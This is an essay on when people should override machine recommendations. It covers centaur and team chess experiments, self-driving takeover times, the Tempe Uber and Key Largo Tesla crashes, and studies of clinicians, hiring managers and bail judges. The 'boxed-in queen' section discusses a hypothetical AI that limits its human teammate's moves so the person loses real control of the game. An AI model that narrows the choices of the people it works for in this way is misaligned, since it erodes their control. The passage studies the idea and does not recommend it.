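### Choosing between two players

To find out what a chooser adds, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, compared a team with each of its members playing alone, entirely in software. Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, took the human's place. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" picked one of their two moves when they disagreed.

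Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, another engine, from 500 opening positions. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with an expert manager, shallow search | 0.4775 |
| Team with an expert manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with an "oracle" manager | 0.799 |

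The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which scored both moves and picked the better one. At its strongest it would have scored 0.942 playing alone, but as a manager it barely reached 0.5. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which the expert rates each move as if an expert will play the rest of the game, even though Maia and Leela will. It might, for example, choose a sacrifice that would work for an expert but that Maia and Leela can't follow up.

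The trained manager was given the position but not the two proposed moves. It learned from results which partner tended to do better in which positions, and it beat the expert, so knowing when to trust each partner was worth more here than superb skill at judging moves. The manager did have some knowledge of chess, because its network paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, though nobody had taught it how pieces move.

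The oracle could simulate what the partners and the opponent would do next, which no manager could do in a real game. Its results show how much a perfect chooser could have gained from the same pairs of moves. The best realistic manager achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over Maia alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then swapped in stronger versions of Leela and strengthened the opponent to match. Both the expert and the trained manager still beat Leela alone when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle still found gains because the weaker partner had the better move in a few important positions, but the other managers couldn't identify those positions. This looks like the history of freestyle chess, although no real people took part and each trained manager was trained with one particular team and opponent.

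There is less evidence from Go. If Aja Huang had been free to reject AlphaGo's recommendations, move 37 would have been an obvious one to reject. Superhuman Go programs have blind spots. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a program to beat a superhuman one and found that people could easily beat the new program. So a person can have something to contribute to the play of a program that would easily beat them. Contributing through a veto is harder, because they would have to recognise the blind spot during the game, before the program's next move made things worse, and otherwise accept the program's moves.

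### Machines that allow for a weaker partner

If the value of a recommended move depends on how well the partner plays afterward, an engine might do better to recommend moves that its partner can handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built engines to do this and tested them in two kinds of team chess (*Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, 2024). In the first, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In the second, "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it.

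The weak partner on both teams was a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team's strong partner was Leela. In the coin-flip game, the best new engine looked two half-moves ahead, allowing for who might make each move, and its team scored 66%. In hand and brain, the best new engine was Maia with a search added, and its team scored 60%. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the coin-flip engine scored only 14% and the hand-and-brain engine 0.5%.

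In the coin-flip games, the new engine's moves gave away slightly more winning chance than Leela's, 1.37 percentage points per move against 1.16. But the engine's weak partner gave away 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. Helping its partner explains only part of that difference, because the engine was also good at setting traps for the other team's weak player.

In hand and brain chess, the stronger partner, Leela, can block Maia's choice by naming a different piece, but Maia still picks the move. When this led Maia to Leela's preferred move, the team's winning chances were 4 to 6 points higher than with Maia's original choice. When Maia picked another move with the named piece, they were 1 or 2 points lower. The restriction still helped overall, since Maia playing alone scored only 40% against the team.

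These partners were also simulations, and the engines had adapted to their partners in quite specific ways. Engines designed for Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues paired them with a different program of similar strength. But someone who takes advice from an engine and then has to play on alone may be right to reject the best move if they wouldn't know what to do after it.

### The boxed-in queen

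In a thought experiment from an online forum, an AI plays White against a person and a second AI, who play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. On Black's other turns, the second AI moves and can use any piece, including the queen. In a 40-move game, the person would get about seven turns.

Suppose the person tells the AI to put winning above everything else. The AI might then arrange the pieces so that the queen has few moves, because an unreliable teammate with a powerful piece is a risk. The person could still make any legal queen move but would lose most of their influence on the game. This could happen even if the AI weren't hostile and understood its instructions correctly.

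One reply is that the instructions were wrong. The person wants to play as well as win, so an AI that shared their goals would let them do both. The thought experiment's author answers that you could measure how much control the person wants and add it to the AI's goal, but the AI would then give them just enough leeway to spoil the game as much as they prefer. This seems an odd sort of freedom, though perhaps similar to what a parent allows a child in a card game.

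Another reply is that the person has some bargaining power, because they could threaten to play bad moves on purpose unless the AI gave them more control. The AI could protect itself by keeping the queen out of the game, but playing without a queen against an opponent who has one is a severe handicap, so it might concede some real choices instead. The threat works only if the AI expects the person to carry it out. Someone who cared solely about winning would have no reason to do so, so the threat is most credible from someone who would rather lose than have no real say. It also weakens as the AI gets better at playing without the queen.

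The coin-flip experiments suggest that an engine doesn't have to box its partner in. It can make a weak partner's turns matter less, or it can leave positions in which the partner is less likely to go wrong, and Hamade and colleagues' best engine won partly by doing the second. Which works better presumably depends on how often the partner moves, since it is hard to win without the help of a partner who plays one turn in two.

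### Why a player may refuse the best move

In chess, the rules fix the goal, and a strong engine can score any move. Few decisions outside games are like that. A navigation app can estimate which route is fastest, but the driver may care more about the view. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a discussion of centaur chess, relays a prediction that no useful partnership of person and machine will last more than ten years before the person becomes a liability. A commenter objected that games with full information and a limited set of options don't support such a general claim. Assisted chess fits the prediction fairly well, but it may be about the least favourable case for the human veto, since the person seldom knows anything about the board that the engine doesn't.

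But games are also an unusually favourable case for letting people be wrong. If an amateur playing alone rejects the engine's move and loses, the loss is almost entirely theirs. They may also have had a good reason to reject it, because choosing moves is most of the enjoyment in chess. Someone who copies every recommendation will get better results but miss most of that enjoyment.

Players and organisers mostly behave as if they agree. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* puts Stockfish's rating nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, yet elite competition has survived, with engines central to preparation and banned during play. When Kasparov and Topalov finished level in 1998, they broke the tie with a blitz game without computers, which The Independent called the only decent chess of the match. Even in correspondence chess, where engines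 are legal and nearly every game is drawn, entries for the world championship preliminaries rose by almost 23% in 2026, although the number of players in ICCF tournaments for earning titles had fallen by about 8% the year before.

With prize money at stake, many players gave up their veto. About half the entrants in the 2007 freestyle qualifier, which led to a final worth $16,000, let their engines play automatically. They could have chosen every move themselves, but perhaps they thought they would make the play worse, or enjoyed building the machine more than playing the game. Automatic play caused so many technical problems that the organisers considered making people enter the moves by hand, which would have put a person at every board but given them no more say over the moves than Huang had in Seoul.

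Teammates change it more, because they share the loss. If Stephen had played a pet move against the engines' and Cramton's advice, he would have risked his friend's chance at the $10,000 first prize as well as his own. That would be unfair if they had agreed to try to win, though it might be fine if they had entered for fun and agreed to take turns being reckless. An engine gives a move the same score whether it is a harmless indulgence in a solo game or a breach of trust in a team one. Outside games, the people who bear the loss often haven't agreed to anything. A doctor may enjoy making a diagnosis as much as Edwards enjoyed his 37-move manoeuvre, but that gives the patient no reason to accept a worse diagnosis.

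## What does a driver's power to override the car achieve?

A chess player sees the engine's move before playing it, but a car that can brake for itself usually does so without waiting for the driver's approval. The driver can then overrule it. So the freedom that matters in a car is mostly the freedom to override, and drivers can use it only if they notice within a few seconds that something is wrong.

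SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation. They differ mainly in who has to watch the road and when a person has to step in.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | When the person must take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver | The driver is always driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | At any moment, perhaps with no warning |
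| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | At any moment, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | System | When the system asks |
| 4 | As level 3, and can reach a safe stop unaided | System | Never, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | Never |

Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, is probably the most demanding for drivers. The car does nearly all the steering and braking, but the driver has to spot its mistakes unprompted and correct them at once. At level 3 the driver can watch a film until the car signals them to take over. That is more comfortable, but it depends on the car detecting early enough that it is about to face a situation it can't handle.

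### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or the appearance of a hazard. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

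At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres a second, so it covers 85 metres before the average driver does anything. Stopping it with firm braking then takes about another 70 metres. When drivers were holding a phone or other device, the average delay before they acted rose to 3.61 seconds, in which the car would travel 113 metres.

The longest average, 19.8 seconds, overstates how long drivers need to take over, because that experiment gave them a 60-second countdown and they had no reason to hurry. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

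The form of the warning also matters. In the few studies that compared them directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning. At motorway speed, a car travels over 40 metres in that time. The difference makes sense, since someone looking at a phone can't see a light on the dashboard.

Real drivers may be slower than these figures suggest. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and people were a full second faster the second time they had to take over. Someone whose car has driven itself faultlessly for months is presumably more like a person taking over for the first time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also warn that some individuals took much longer than the average, and that collisions happen among these outliers. A designer who allowed only the average of 2.72 seconds would leave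 many drivers too little time.

A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of level 2 and 3 automation, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause the crashes, or dangerous situations may cause both the haste and the crashes. The review also associates urgent requests with longer takeover times, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, so the effect of urgency may depend on how researchers define it.

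Anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, according to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, while 10 seconds is adequate according to another. At 70 mph, a car travels 313 metres in 10 seconds. The test car in the next case had radar that could detect objects up to 180 metres ahead, which at that speed gives less than six seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle. A level 3 car can slow down while it waits for the driver, but it can't rely on the driver to deal with something it has only just detected.

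### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to reach level 4, but during testing an operator sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road, as a driver must at level 2. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

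| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor labels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
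| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

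The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected her in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

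Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. Detecting an emergency triggered the pause, which gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The system gave no alert when the pause began. If it could still avoid the collision afterwards within its braking limit, it would brake. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

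Uber relied on the operator to supply the judgement that its software lacked. Formally, she had complete power to override the car. She could take control by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob, and company rules required her to keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls. But the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and an average driver needs more than ten times as long to react. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have been too late.

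The operator could have acted without an alert if she had been watching the road. The NTSB found that she was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the moving part of the trip looking down. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a bend, but drivers in the level 2 experiments took 2.14 seconds on average. A slightly slower driver could still have swerved or hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

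People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it fails less often. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person might have noticed Herzberg or the phone.

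The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and emergency brake. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. But a British research centre's track test with a crash dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

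In this case an automatic brake would probably have done more good than the operator's power to intervene. Uber later left Volvo's automatic brake on, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

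The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB explains accidents but doesn't assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company in 2019, and charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had switched off the emergency brake and removed the second operator, but nobody else faced charges.

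### When overriding makes things worse

In Tempe the operator overrode the car too late. In Key Largo, Florida, the driver had been overriding part of the system for some time, and that seems to have made the crash worse.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

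In a statement quoted by WYSU (2025), Tesla said that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that the driver, McGee, was "pressing the accelerator, speeding and overriding the car's system". But according to the pre-trial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee never pressed the pedal more than a fifth of the way, so Autopilot stayed engaged and the car kept steering. The two sides disagreed about whether he had also disabled the automatic emergency brake.

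McGee had therefore overridden the speed limit, and apparently the cruise control's braking, but not the steering. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. If he had been steering as well, he might have been more reluctant to reach for the floor. He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely, but thought the car would stop for a parked car. To use an override well, a driver needs to know what the car will still do afterwards.

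The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian while McGee was reaching for his phone, but it gave no audible warning. Autopilot shut itself off with another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, while McGee was looking at the floor. The average driver needs more time than that to react.

Tesla also had reason to know that this driver was inattentive. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he had ignored its warnings. He often then pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had received one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that disabling Autopilot for longer would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

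Tesla has good arguments on its side. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked. Drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones, and some have run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed in an ordinary car.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed about $243 million, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026).

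Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups support the appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that McGee "overrode every safety feature" and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The first claim looks too strong, since the steering was still on and the emergency brake's status was in dispute.

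The plaintiffs said the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The brief objects that the last of these would make the car stop more often for threats that weren't there, and the car behind might then hit it. The same worry led Uber to hold off braking in Tempe. It is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the other two proposals, because keeping Autopilot off a road with stop signs or locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts would not make a car brake for false threats.

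The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or roughly $128 million, Electrek reported. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

In a more recent crash, the driver overrode the car more drastically. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reported that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated driving system was engaged. The woman's family sued the driver and Tesla within a week. The NTSB has since found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's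 *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The driver's account and the NTSB's finding could both be true if Autopilot was on until the driver floored the pedal. The finding doesn't explain why the driver did that. People sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and a car that treats a floored accelerator as deliberate will then speed up when the driver wants to slow down. The finding also doesn't decide the lawsuit, because the family can still argue that Tesla should have designed the override differently.

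### Which decisions should the driver win?

An automatic emergency brake is designed for a driver who hasn't reacted. Volvo's system, for example, warns the driver first and brakes only if they neither brake nor steer away. In the simulations of the Tempe crash, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, which leaves most people no time to consider whether they agree.

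Drivers can generally still cancel automatic braking with a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator. This is useful if the car brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind. But the drivers who can do this within a second or so are mostly those already pressing a pedal, including some who have pressed the wrong pedal by mistake.

A car can treat overrides differently depending on the situation. Some models already limit their power if the driver floors the accelerator while stationary or moving slowly towards an obstacle directly ahead. Drivers rarely have a good reason to do this, so wrongly blocking the command does little harm. On a motorway, accelerating might be the only way to escape a collision, and blocking it could kill someone. In the earlier veto inequality, the harm from a wrongly blocked override is therefore far greater on the motorway than in front of the obstacle.

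Speed assistance gives drivers more room to disagree. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include a system that recognises the speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car back. The driver can override it with the accelerator or switch it off. That seems sensible, because cameras misread signs, maps go out of date and exceeding the limit for a few seconds is rarely disastrous. It also lets people speed on purpose, but many drivers now speed without noticing, and the system can at least make them aware of it so that they can decide whether to slow down.

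The 45 mph cap in McGee's car worked in a similar way and was easy to override. But he also lost the cruise control's braking when he exceeded the cap, which seems worse. There is no obvious reason why a driver's request to go faster should also stop the car from braking for parked cars, unless the braking can't work at that speed. The car's collision warning and emergency brake could both operate at up to 90 mph, though neither activated.

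### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no driver to override it. Passengers can usually end the ride by asking it to pull over, but they can't steer.

Most companies employ people to help their cars from a distance. Waymo says its cars contact remote staff in confusing situations, such as when a road is partly closed by cones. The staff can look through the cameras, answer a query from the car or suggest a path. The car remains in control and can disregard a suggestion that conflicts with its sensor data.

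Remote assistance for a self-driving car reverses the usual roles, because the person makes the recommendation and the car can reject it. This makes sense for decisions that depend on the last half-second, since the remote worker sees video with a delay and the car can detect a cyclist who has just appeared. It makes less sense if the worker has information the car lacks, such as that the police have closed the road because of a gas leak.

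Remote staff have more power in some other services. Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in China, has described remote drivers who can take over the steering. These drivers would face the same takeover problem as someone in the driver's seat, plus a video delay, so remote driving seems better suited to moving a stopped car than to preventing a crash.

The safety record so far gives little support to the idea that a car needs someone on board who can override it. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo had a reason to choose favourable benchmarks, however. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths, because people in the United States drive nearly 100 million miles for each death.

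The evidence for supervised systems is less encouraging. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little sign that level 2 systems prevent crashes, beyond the benefit of features such as emergency braking. This doesn't show that removing the driver makes a car safer, because Waymo's cars also have far more sensors than an ordinary level 2 car and operate only in areas the company has chosen and mapped. Without a driver, McGee's Tesla would still have gone through the stop sign. But the comparison suggests that a driver's power to override is a poor substitute for a car that can drive safely on its own.

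### The British approach to liability

If a car is driving itself, it seems unfair to prosecute the person in the driving seat for how it drives. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by creating the legal role of "user-in-charge", someone in a position to control the car while an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car then runs a red light, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of an offence. The company that obtained the authorisation is accountable to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

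The protection covers only the way the car drives. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. They also have to stay fit to drive, because the car may issue a "transition demand", a formal request to take over. The car has to give them enough time to respond, and cope safely if they don't. Once that time runs out, the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving again. A demand issued 0.2 seconds before a collision, like the alert in Tempe, would not allow enough time.

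Injured people don't have to wait for anyone to decide whether the person or the software was at fault. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the car's insurer generally pays them first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

A level 2 driver gets no such protection, because a car that needs constant watching can't qualify as self-driving under the Act. McGee would have been just as liable in England as in Florida. But the Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it hasn't been authorised to. This might discourage manufacturers from using a name like Autopilot.

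The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and companies could begin small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

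## Do people reject the right recommendations?

The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo had a few seconds to override the car, and neither was watching the road. A judge, a doctor or a hiring manager usually sees a recommendation before anyone acts on it and has minutes to consider it. If the freedom to reject recommendations improves decisions anywhere, it should do so in jobs like these.

Counting rejections doesn't show whether people reject the right recommendations. A doctor who rejects a fifth of an AI's diagnoses might be rejecting mostly wrong ones or mostly correct ones. To find out which, researchers need to know how those cases would have turned out if the doctor had accepted the AI's diagnoses. That is often difficult, because they can observe only what happened after the decision the doctor actually made.

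### Beating the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, so the results largely reflect how well people accept and reject advice.

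Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations so they could combine tests with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two of the tasks show this clearly because they used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy. The last column is a calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their errors were independent. This is the highest accuracy the pair could reach by always choosing the right answer when either partner had it.

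| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, people could have gained a lot by choosing well between their own judgment and the machine's, but they got most of that gain only in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people will choose worst when the machine is better at the task than they are.

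Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might not apply to chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

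AI agents did nearly all the work on the newer analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The results also vary greatly between experiments, and an average over tasks as different as heart scans and marketing copy is a poor guide to any particular job. Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

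The advice to use whichever partner is better also has a practical problem. Someone has to know which partner is better before the decisions are made, and keep checking that this is still true.

### Too much trust and too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission, such as missing a tumour because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, such as ordering a biopsy because the software flagged a harmless shadow. In both cases, evidence that the software was wrong was available, but the person didn't look for it or didn't use it.

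Wrong recommendations can greatly reduce people's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

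Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement, even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term in 2015. They found that after people see an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake, they lose confidence in the algorithm more quickly.

A milder form of rejection is to consider a recommendation but give it too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they underweighted it. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

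De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find, and most evidence of aversion comes from forecasting, where even a good algorithm is often wrong. The chest X-ray study doesn't fit that pattern. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind, which doesn't fit it either. In the paper's own pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones.

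People need to be sceptical in the right cases, so it is difficult to give them general advice. A warning to be more sceptical would have helped the radiologists reading mammograms but harmed those reading chest X-rays.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests that it is hard to tell which recommendations to reject. Clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They initially disagreed with the AI 499 times. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of those cases and were correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in 33.

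Seniority made some difference. Professors were correct in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Accepting all of these recommendations would have been better than the 33 correct rejections if the AI was right in more than 33 of the 71 cases where a rejection led to a wrong answer. In the rest of those 71 cases, the clinician and the AI were both wrong, so rejecting the recommendation neither helped nor hurt.

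### Managers and judges who thought they knew better

Outside the laboratory, people often know things an AI system doesn't, which should make their rejections more valuable. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for this benefit at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire the people they preferred.

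Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one and left a yellow or green one unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants. They measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and every firm paid for training that could last weeks.

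Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays about 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. The test seems to have lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

Managers may overrule a hiring test because they learned something useful from meeting the applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by comparing applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that recorded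 output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that people hired against the test's ranking made up for leaving sooner by working faster.

Nobody randomly assigned the managers' discretion. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down looks as if they ignored the test. The result held up among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this should happen less. But it is an average, and managers were surely right to overrule the test in some cases.

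*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides more detail about individuals. It covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial in jail, and by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm recommended release or detention, using factors such as age and criminal record. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

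A lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court, but that may reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to reject.

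These figures depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody could observe. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use lenient judges' results to estimate how the defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Without that estimate, the share of underperforming judges could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every jailed defendant. Several ways of making the estimate gave similar answers, which supports the 90% figure, but it is still considerably less certain than a simple count.

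The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They rejected its recommendations about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. They also had similar years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to be that they used information the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

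Most of this information was in a written report that every judge received. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so the better judges' advantage came from picking out what mattered in the report, not from observing the defendant at length. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants.

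### Catching the wrong score

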